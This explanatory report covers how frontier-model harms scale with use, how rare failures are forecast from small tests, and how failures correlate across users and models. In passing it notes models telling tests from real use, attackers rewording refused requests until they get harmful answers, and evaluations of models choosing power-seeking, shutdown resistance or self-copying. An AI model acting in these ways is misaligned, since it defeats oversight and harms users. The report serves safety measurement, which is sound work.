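# Managing harms that grow with the wide deployment of frontier AI models

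## Why harm grows with the number of users, and what can be done about it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Current examples are the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Their developers, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, deploy them, which means making them available to the public, to selected customers or to the company's own staff. People use them to write, to program, to ask about an illness or a contract, and increasingly to carry out whole tasks on a computer unattended. Occasionally a model gives an answer that hurts the person who asked, or complies with a request for help in hurting someone else. Either event can be very rare per conversation and still happen every day, because people send the most popular models billions of messages a day.

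The harm a model causes depends partly on how many people use it and how much they use it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) judge that deployment is growing faster than anyone's ability to measure and manage the risks, and that safety incidents already affect millions of users. Their research agenda, the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

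### Current reach

ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, up from more than 900 million in February 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced in October that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The other figures below come from *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, an October 2026 comparison by The News in Data. It also covers the chatbots Meta AI, which Meta offers inside WhatsApp and Instagram, and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. It includes estimates by the market-research firm Sensor Tower, which uses the same method for every app.

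| Chatbot | Company's own latest count | Sensor Tower's estimate of monthly users, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion weekly (September 2026) | 1.1 billion |
| Gemini | 1 billion monthly (October 2026) | 662 million |
| Meta AI | 1 billion monthly (May 2025) | no figure |
| Grok | 117 million monthly (March 2026) | no figure |
| Claude | none published | 245 million |

These counts are less reliable than they look. For the month in which Google announced 900 million Gemini users, Sensor Tower estimated 662 million. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in a 2025 study that they counted accounts, and browser cookies for visitors who had not signed in, so one person could be counted several times. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that there is no reliable public estimate of how many distinct people the 1.2 billion represents. Adding up the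 rows would also overcount, because many people use more than one chatbot.

The number of uses matters more than the number of accounts for estimating harm, but less public data is available on it. ChatGPT handled more than 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025, up from about 1 billion seven months earlier, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT now handles 2.5 billion prompts a day*. OpenAI has disclosed no newer daily figure, according to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, but the true number is almost certainly higher by now. ChatGPT had a little over 700 million weekly users in July 2025, so at the same rate per user, 1.2 billion users would send more than 4 billion messages a day. The number each person sends has also tended to rise. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* found that messages grew faster than weekly users between June 2024 and June 2025. OpenAI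 reported in the summer of 2026 that people send about 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up, according to TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026).

People use AI models through chatbot apps and through other companies' products, which send requests to the same models. Users of those products may not know which model they are dealing with. Google's models processed nearly 32 billion tokens (fragments of words) a minute from such products in October, up 40 percent in three months, Rijo reported.

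### The arithmetic of expected harm

Engineers who work on product safety define risk by the probability of harm and its severity. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, adopt that definition for frontier models. Multiplying by the number of uses gives the expected harm over a period:

expected harm = number of uses × probability of harm per use × severity of each harm

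A model can be as safe per conversation as it was a year ago and still do far more harm in total, because people use it more. Suppose people hold a billion conversations a day with a model, and one in a million ends in some particular harm. The expected number of cases is 1,000 a day, or 365,000 a year. If use doubles and the model stays the same, the expected number rises to 2,000 a day, and the developer must halve the rate to one in two million to return to 1,000. When ChatGPT's daily prompts rose from 1 billion to 2.5 billion over seven months, OpenAI would have had to cut the rate of any given failure by 60 percent to keep the number of cases level.

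The formula is simple, but it can mislead because its probability and severity are both averages. The probability is averaged over everyone who uses the model, so it can change as new people arrive. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes a user base that is becoming more global and more diverse, and people who use the chatbot for a broader range of tasks over time. So a rate measured on last year's users, languages and tasks may not hold this year. Averaging severity can also make a thousand wasted afternoons count as much as one death, depending on the weights chosen.

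### Five ways in which reach matters

Ordinary failures increase in proportion to use, and this is the only effect that the formula captures completely. For example, a chatbot may state a wrong dose or invent a legal precedent, and testers know roughly how often this happens. If it happens once in 10,000 conversations, a trial with 10,000 conversations a day produces about one case a day, which a support team can investigate by hand. At a billion conversations a day, the same rate produces 100,000 cases, too many for people to investigate one by one.

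Greater use also reveals failures that nobody has seen before. A failure that occurs once in 100 billion conversations would appear on average about once every 270 years at a million conversations a day, but once every 100 days at a billion a day. A test of 10,000 conversations before release has about one chance in ten million of revealing it. The risk from events too rare to show up in an ordinary test is called tail risk. A developer can only estimate it indirectly, for instance through extreme-value forecasting, which extrapolates from the worst results of a small test.

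A flaw in a widely used model can also harm many people at once. A fault that harms 1,000 people every day for a year causes the same expected harm as one that harms 365,000 people on a single day, but hospitals or banks that cope with the first may collapse under the second. Such a correlated failure becomes more dangerous as more people depend on the same model. According to Apptopia data reported by Fortune (2026), ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1 percent to 45.3 percent in the year to early 2026, when Gemini held 25.2 percent. A more even split limits how many people one company's mistake can hurt, provided that rival models do not fail in the same way.

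Harm from misuse comes from the few users who intend it. If one person in ten million would use a model to attack a hospital's computers, a model with a million users probably has no such user, while one with 1.2 billion has about 120. Each can try again after a refusal, so an average rate per conversation is a poor measure of the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that misuse has grown steeply, above all in cyberattacks and in sexual imagery, including "nudification", the making of fake nude pictures of real people. Wider reach and more capable models are both possible causes, and incident counts cannot separate their effects.

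Finally, small influences on individuals can add up to a large effect on a society. If a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users leads one in a thousand to put off seeing a doctor, that is 1.2 million people out of 1.2 billion. A reviewer might not find any single conversation harmful, and the patients may never connect the delay to the chatbot. The probability needed for the formula is hard to estimate, because one would have to compare people who use the chatbot with similar people who do not.

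Benefits also grow in proportion to use. In the example with 1,000 harmful cases a day, 999,999,000 other conversations take place, and many of them help someone. A developer could prevent all the harmful cases by withdrawing the model, but everyone who relied on it would lose that help. Minimizing the number of harms is therefore not the only goal, and Ziosi and colleagues describe risk management as reducing risk to an acceptable level. Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot should look at the rate of harm per use, whereas a health ministry preparing for the consequences needs the total number of cases. Weighing benefits against harms has limits, though. A schoolgirl whose classmates make a fake nude picture of her gets nothing in return when millions of other people use AI to draft emails. It is also hard to see how any number of small conveniences could make up for a harm on the scale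 of a pandemic.

### What can be done, and when

A strategy can lower the probability of harm per use, the number of people a flaw can reach, or the severity of the damage. The options still available depend on when someone acts.

Developers can test and change a model before release. Testers send it dangerous or delicate requests and count the bad answers. Forecasters can extrapolate from those counts to estimate the rate of rarer failures, and researchers can give the new model past users' conversations to see how it would have replied. Both approaches rely on samples far smaller than real use, and some models can distinguish tests from real use. To lower the rate of bad answers, developers train a model to refuse certain requests or filter dangerous material out of its training data. Bengio and colleagues consider this filtering the hardest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model,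 whose parameters anyone can download.

At release, the developer decides who gets the model. In a staged release, it goes to successively larger groups, with a check at each step, so that a flaw can be caught when a thousand people have the model rather than a billion. Bengio and colleagues recommend this approach, modeled on clinical trials, to check for effects on mental health. Releasing to small groups first will reveal common failures but probably miss rare ones. Under restricted access, only vetted users get the model or one of its capabilities. This suits misuse, where the danger comes from a few people, but vetting also turns away honest users. Many developers set out such choices in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for and what they will do if they find them. Publishing a model's weights removes most of these options, because a developer cannot recall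 copies that other people hold.

During use, a safeguard classifier, which is a separate model, can check a model's inputs and outputs and flag or block harmful ones. Its errors also grow with use. At a billion conversations a day, a classifier that wrongly blocks one harmless conversation in a thousand (a false positive) stops about a million of them daily. Where a model acts on a user's behalf, the check has to cover actions too. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check that runs before the company's always-on agents do anything. Monitoring means searching production data, the records of real use, for signs of harm. It can find what the tests missed, but only after someone has been harmed, and it reduces users' privacy. When monitoring finds a problem, the developer can make a deployment correction, such as adding a new limit, returning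 to an earlier version or withdrawing the model entirely. In the worked example, each day of delay leads to another 1,000 cases.

Legislators can require tests, warnings and incident reports, and can reserve the heavier duties for the largest companies. Liability makes a developer pay for harm it has caused, which gives it a reason to take care as long as victims can prove the cause and the company has the money. An insurer takes over part of the cost in exchange for a premium. Ziosi and colleagues do not count such transfers of risk as mitigation, because moving a loss to someone else does not in itself prevent it. Insurance reduces harm only if insurers charge careful developers less or refuse to cover careless ones.

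The rest of society can also prepare so that a failure or an attack does less damage, which is usually called societal adaptation or societal resilience. For example, software maintainers can patch weaknesses faster, and companies that synthesise DNA can screen their orders for dangerous sequences. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues made resilience a fourth main area of research, alongside risk assessment, development and control, arguing that the growth in incidents had shown prevention alone to be insufficient. Their case is most convincing for open-weight models, which they place 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If a closed developer withholds a dangerous ability, a model with the same ability may be free to download within about a year, so the restriction is useful if people prepare during the delay.

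OpenAI (2026) uses the word resilience more loosely, and its public policy agenda applies it to AI literacy, help for workers changing jobs and the labelling of deepfakes. These measures mostly address slow changes, while the Singapore list is largely about attacks and accidents. There is reason to be a little wary of adaptation in either sense when a developer recommends it, because other people do the work and pay for it, including people who never chose to use the model. Adaptation is also slow. A water utility, for example, does not replace its control systems in a few months. Prevention could also do more, since Bengio and colleagues also conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents.

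If so, developers' motives and resources matter as much as their methods, and both depend on capital. Investors' money can pay for monitoring and damages, but it can also pay for faster user growth. Several kinds of evidence can help show which of these happens. Economic theory shows what follows from assumptions about incentives, and comparing forecasts with outcomes shows whether a method predicts well. Controlled tests and trials can isolate a cause, but usually on a small scale. Usage data cover the full scale of deployment, but developers hold most of the data and choose what to publish. Case studies show what a company did, but seldom what would have happened otherwise. Legal and financial records show a company's duties and resources, but not how much care it takes.

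## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Suppose testers put 1,000 dangerous requests to a new model and it refuses them all. They can then be 95 percent confident that it complies with fewer than about 3 such requests in 1,000. If users then send a million similar requests, the model could still give about 3,000 harmful answers. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million requests without a failure.

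Testers can learn more from the same 1,000 requests by measuring how close the model came to complying. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such measurements to forecast what would happen with many more queries. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested Anthropic's models.

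### Three measures of risk

The method starts from the elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a given query, asked once, produces a given unwanted behaviour. Two queries that were each asked once and refused may have values of p that differ a thousandfold. Testers can estimate p by asking the same question many times and counting how often the behaviour appears. If the behaviour is producing one exact sentence, they can calculate p without sampling, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word.

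For a deployment with n queries, whose elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, Jones and colleagues define three risks:

worst-query risk = the largest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ

behaviour frequency = the share of queries with p above a chosen threshold τ

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Worst-query risk measures how often the most effective query produces the behaviour. Behaviour frequency counts the queries that produce it more often than a threshold τ, so a τ of 0.5 means more than half the time. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when users ask each query once, and it can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.00001 probability of producing a harmful answer, none would be useful to an attacker, but the aggregate risk is 63 percent.

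Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the largest p. The task is therefore to estimate p for the worst query in a million from a test of only a thousand.

### Fitting a line to the ten worst queries

Hydrologists face a similar problem when they estimate the height of a once-in-500-years flood from 50 years of records. They use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution, whatever the rest of the data look like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, whose tail becomes a straight line on a suitable scale. The forecast then takes four steps:

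1. Measure p for each query in the test.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate for each the share S of all queries that would score higher. Fit a straight line through the ten points: log S = aψ + b.
4. For a deployment with n queries, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Convert it back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

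An invented example with two points instead of ten shows what the line implies. Say the worst query in 100 has a p of 0.0001 and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 0.001. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is a quarter less. A straight line means that it keeps falling by a quarter with every tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | p for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
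| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | 0.05 |

The worst query in a million would thus succeed about one time in 20, although a tester who asked each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably have seen only refusals. The double logarithm keeps the forecast p below 1. In the example, p rises tenfold from the first row to the second, and someone who continued that trend would get a p of 1 at a million queries and an impossible 10 at ten million.

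However, the forecast is sensitive to small errors in the test. If the worst query in 1,000 had a p of 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the forecast for a million queries would be 0.014. With a p of 0.002, it would be 0.15. A fourfold range in one measurement therefore produces a tenfold range in the forecast. Fitting ten points reduces this noise but does not remove it, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts depend on which queries are in the test.

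The method uses the Gumbel type partly because of an analogy. Drawing more queries and keeping the worst is a little like training a model for longer, and a model's average error in predicting text is known to fall along a similar curve as training continues. The analogy makes the straight line plausible but doesn't prove it, so the case for the method depends mainly on how its forecasts compare with outcomes.

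### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues chose 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries about each, all meant to draw out harmful instructions. The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, then compared each forecast with the actual worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They tested Anthropic models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both.

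The researchers used a log-normal method as a baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and not just the top ten. The table gives the average error of both methods in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low. Errors can be compared between columns but not between rows, because the researchers measured behaviour frequency using the probability of a key word instead of a whole sentence.

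| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line clearly beats the bell curve, which mostly reflects ordinary queries. But its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72 percent of the worst-query forecasts came within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. A developer who makes a single forecast before a release can't know which group it belongs to. Increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

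The direction of the error matters too, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. An unbiased method would underestimate worst-query risk half the time; the line did so 34 percent of the time and the log-normal method 72 percent. Whether a tendency to overestimate is useful depends on how the forecast is used. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared other estimators on small models. A method that tended to overestimate could rank best when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, while a less biased method often ranked best when both errors were penalized equally.

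The forecast's tendency to run high is not a dependable safety margin. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) traces an upward bias to the way the line is fitted. The standard formula treats the highest test scores as slightly more common than they typically are, which makes the forecast rise too fast. The size of this bias depends on the number of points, how far the line is extrapolated and the shape of the tail, so a developer who wants a margin would do better to add one deliberately.

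Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that is closer to what a developer wants to know. They put 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually 100 times each, and counted the answers that contained a key term from the harmful instructions. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for the assumption that deployment would be no worse than the test. Part of the improvement probably comes from the narrower range of rates, since 100 answers can't show a rate between zero and 1 percent. When the worst query succeeded less than half the time in the test but more than half the time in deployment, the forecast gave warning in 75 percent of cases.

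The method also worked for behaviour that no user asked for. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a company gives a chatbot to set it up for a job such as sales or medical advice. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in an open-ended task.

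All these forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, because the researchers also had to run the larger set to check them. A service that handles a billion conversations a day is six orders of magnitude larger than a test of 1,000 queries. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but their experiments covered at most the first three orders of magnitude, on models that Anthropic has since replaced.

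### Measuring p when harmful answers are rare

The forecast needs a value of p for every test query, and asking each question thousands of times takes a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. But a model can word the same instructions in many ways, and this method counts only one of them.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first measured how much harmful behavior goes unseen when a model is judged on a single answer. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests from a standard test set, without any of the tricks people use to get round refusals. They compared each model's most predictable answer with 10,000 random ones, and a separate AI model judged which answers were harmful.

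| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on single answers, but after 10,000 answers per request, the share of requests with at least one answer judged harmful differs by ten percentage points between them. Some of the rise in this share with repeated sampling could come from the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of requests even if the model never complied. But the judge used in the test flagged at least one answer for only 17.9 percent of requests to Olmo-3-7B. Unless it erred far more often on the other models' answers, its mistakes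 cannot explain most of their increase.

To measure such small probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They made an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more readily, sampled answers from it, and corrected for the alteration:

estimated p = (1/k) × the sum over all k answers of h × (P_original / P_altered)

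Here k is the number of sampled answers, and h is 1 if the judge finds an answer harmful and 0 otherwise. P_original and P_altered are the probabilities of that exact answer under the original and the altered model. In an invented example, the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered one once in ten. Of 500 answers from the altered model, about 50 are harmful. If each is 1,000 times less likely under the original, it counts as 0.001, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's true rate. A tester who sampled 500 answers from the original model instead would have had only a 5 percent chance of seeing a harmful one.

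In the experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to reach the same accuracy. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and for made-up facts in reply to innocent questions, though only on sets of 20 questions each.

Importance sampling is unreliable when the altered model rarely produces some of the answers that matter. Suppose the altered model almost never gives half of the original model's harmful answers. Most samples will then contain none of them, so the estimate will usually be about half the true value, and nothing in the sample will reveal the error. Occasionally one will appear with an enormous weight, and the estimate will be far too high. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage. They also point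 out that the method of Angell and colleagues needs examples of the failure to start with, which is a problem for a failure nobody has seen. Their own version needs no such examples, and they checked it for events as rare as one in a billion. They used small models and simple events, such as the appearance of a particular word, so that they could compare the estimates with a known answer.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate rare failures without altering the model. The paper estimates that plain sampling would take about a million answers for a one-in-100,000 event. The method instead pauses the model at intervals while it writes many answers in parallel, and sorts the unfinished answers by how likely each seems to end badly. It copies the most worrying ones and drops some of the ordinary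 ones, adjusting the weights so that the total probability stays the same. Poor sorting wastes effort but does not bias the result, which is an advantage over importance sampling when nobody knows what the failure looks like.

### Models that outsiders can only query

Angell, Yang and Liu and their colleagues all use information from inside the model. Developers can get this information from their own models, but outside auditors, like customers, can usually only send prompts and read responses. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) designed a method for that situation in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* and tested it on ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

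They generate prompts by turning random numbers into strings of 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small open model. They send up to 1,000 of these to the target model, rank the responses by severity and keep the worst tenth. Then they vary the prompts that led to those responses, accept only variations that are at least as severe as the cutoff, and repeat until some responses reach the level of interest. After j rounds of narrowing, the estimate is:

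estimated probability = 0.1ʲ × the share of the last group that reaches the target level

If a fifth of the responses left after two rounds reach the target, the probability is 0.1² × 0.2, or 0.002. The method estimates the probability of one very rare event by measuring a series of fairly common ones.

Eshra and colleagues measured wasteful behaviours rather than dangerous ones. These were extremely long responses and, for the open-weight models, endless repetition. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 ran past 20,000 tokens on about 1.3 percent of the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high setting, did so on about 0.03 percent. The Claude estimate took 3,700 queries, and plain sampling with that many queries would have found about one case. In four configurations where they also ran plain sampling, the two methods agreed within the margin of error.

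However, these probabilities describe random strings of tokens, not what people type. A safety filter blocked 73 percent of the starting prompts sent to Claude. When the researchers used a different small model to generate the prompts, some estimates changed by up to a factor of 100. The researchers say the figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. An auditor could use them to compare models under identical conditions, but should not multiply them by the number of users to calculate expected harm.

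### Whether the test resembles real use

The same difficulty affects forecasts made from realistic queries. According to Schwarzer and Niekum, the straight-line method is accurate only if the tail stays straight up to the scale of deployment and the test includes the kinds of query that will cause the worst results.

They tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open-weight models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst score among 2,050, only eight times as many, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. Jones and colleagues' forecasts tended to be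 too high. The results probably differed because a single model wrote Jones and colleagues' queries from a single set of instructions, which made them much more uniform than the public's messages.

A varied population can contain a rare kind of query that a small test misses. Schwarzer and Niekum reproduced this in an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret and specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts. At that rate, a test of 44 prompts has an 87 percent chance of containing no attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94 percent chance of containing at least one. A forecast from such a test then describes only the ordinary prompts, and nothing in the test reveals the gap. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives a more everyday example, using test questions made by filling in templates. Failures were spread roughly evenly over the names,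 drinks and places in the questions but clustered at a few values of certain other variables, so testers could vary the names a thousand times and still miss the values that cause failures.

How people use a model also changes after release. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew their test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the other types, the forecast's squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two populations of queries can be almost identical by the usual statistical measures and still have arbitrarily different worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. So a developer cannot rely on a general check that this year's traffic looks like last year's.

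People who want a harmful answer also reword their request after a refusal rather than sending queries at random. Angell and colleagues had another chatbot rewrite 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. On Phi-4, rewording one request about spreading xenophobia raised it from about one in a million to 19%. An attacker who keeps the versions that work best could get in a few hundred attempts a harmful answer that random sampling would produce once in a million. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt, so their forecast is better read as a minimum estimate of the risk from determined ones.

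Angell and colleagues did find that their estimates predicted the worst case among queries they had held back. That was an easier task, because they split the rewritten requests at random, so versions of the same request could end up in both the test set and the held-back set. The held-back set was also little more than twice the size of the test set.

Agents raise a further problem because the aggregate-risk formula multiplies probabilities as if queries were independent. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same assumption and excludes long conversations and agents for that reason. An agent that misreads an instruction in its first step may repeat the mistake in the next fifty, and a forecast based on separate questions would not account for this.

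Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release by tracking the highest elicitation probability in real use and refitting the line as queries arrive. This would estimate how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. Developers can also draw the test from past conversations and replay them through a new model. Both methods would make the sample more realistic, but they don't help with kinds of queries that nobody has sent yet.

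Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by training it until its worst cases fall on the line. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. The training needs a safeguard, because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. Without one, the error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. A model might also learn to leak the password later in its reply, in a part the score does not cover. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model before and after training with the safeguard, and the number of leaks fell from 388 to none. They have not tried the method on any model with more than 8 billion parameters.

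## Failures shared by many users at once

If a million people each consult a different doctor, some of them get bad advice every day. But the doctors make different mistakes, and the number of victims barely changes from one day to the next. If the same million people consult one model, many of them can get the same bad advice on the same day. The average number of victims may be identical in the two cases. The difference lies in how far a bad day exceeds the average, which a standard formula describes:

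variance of the number of failures = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

N is the number of users, p is each user's probability of a failure in a given period, and ρ is the average correlation between the failures of any two users. A ρ of 0 means failures are independent, and a ρ of 1 means either every user fails or none does. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures the typical distance from the average.

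If each of a million users has a probability p of 0.0001 of experiencing a failure on a given day, the average is 100 failures a day, whatever the correlation ρ between users' failures. If failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 10. If ρ is 0.01, the variance is about 10,000 times larger and the standard deviation is about 1,000.

| Users | Average failures a day | Standard deviation if ρ = 0 | Standard deviation if ρ = 0.01 |
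|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 316 | 1,000,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between users' failures matters at scale, because a million users form about 500 billion pairs. For example, 99 days without a single failure followed by a day with 10,000 would produce that correlation. Adding users doesn't smooth out these spikes. If failures were independent, going from a million users to a billion would cut the standard deviation of daily failures from 10 percent of the average to 0.3 percent, but with a correlation of 0.01 it stays at ten times the average.

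Users of one model share its parameters, standing instructions, filters and updates. A fault in any of these can affect every user, as happened with an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025. Differences between users' questions and randomness in the model's word choice lower ρ. Human advisers are not fully independent either, since doctors, for example, learn from the same textbooks.

### When sharing one good model is better

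Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many decision-makers on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy fields planted with a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can do harm even when nothing causes the shared algorithm to fail. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

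The algorithm is more accurate than either human, and each firm does better by using it whatever the other firm does. Yet the two firms together can hire worse employees than if both had kept their human evaluators. When the shared ranking puts an excellent candidate near the bottom, both firms miss her, whereas a second, independent evaluator might notice her. The proof requires that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either is better on average than its second choice. It also requires that the firm hiring second benefits when its rival chooses less accurately, because better candidates are then left over.

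The loss in their examples is small: about 4 percent in one case with three candidates, and a fall in each firm's result from 0.552 to 0.551 in a case with three firms. It was not known how large the loss could get until Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that the best possible total is at most twice what firms reach when each chooses for itself. This holds for any number of firms and sources of advice, provided that each source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. The loss can be arbitrarily large if there is no limit on how far sources can violate that condition.

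In the same model, the two firms do better by sharing an algorithm once it is accurate enough, because a nearly perfect ranking finds the best two candidates for both. For some patterns of error, sharing makes no difference, and for others the second firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) concluded that a shared algorithm also raises applicants' overall welfare, all else equal, though the effect on any one applicant depends on how employers value that person and on the applicant's own tolerance for risk.

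For chatbot users, the choice between one shared model and a mixture of independent models depends on whether the timing of harm matters. Suppose the shared model causes 100 failures a day on average, and a mixture of weaker models causes 500. If each failure does the same damage whenever it happens, the shared model does a fifth as much damage. But a shared model's failures can happen all at once, and if hospitals can treat 600 victims a day but not 10,000, the mixture may lead to fewer deaths.

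The averages also hide who bears the failures. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied what they call outcome homogenization, where the same individuals get a bad result from every system they deal with. They measure it as a ratio:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the systems failed independently

If three banks each wrongly reject 10 percent of applicants, independent errors would leave 0.1 percent with no loan at all. If the real share is 2 percent, the ratio of actual to expected shared rejections is 20. In experiments on credit and census data, systems trained on exactly the same examples usually had a higher ratio than systems trained on different examples from the same source. Their error rates were almost identical, so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed the difference. Building on the same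 general-purpose model had mixed effects. In the image tests, models trained from scratch had the most homogeneous failures, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Switching some users to another company's model reduces the correlation between users' failures only if that model makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison, used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to another 12,032. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time in the first set and 42 percent in the second. Picking wrong options at random would have produced 33 and 13 percent. Some excess is unsurprising, since a well-made question has one tempting wrong option. The more worrying result is that accurate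 models shared more of their errors than weak ones did, even when different companies had built them.

Recent models also tend to fail on the same inputs. In *FinGREAT* (2026), a test of classifying financial passages, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each misclassified 35 of 483 passages. Both misclassified 27 of the same passages, while chance alone would have produced an overlap of two or three. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared the documents that pairs of models mislabelled. In one task, both models were wrong on 52 percent of the documents that at least one of them mislabelled, compared with about 13 percent expected if their errors were unrelated.

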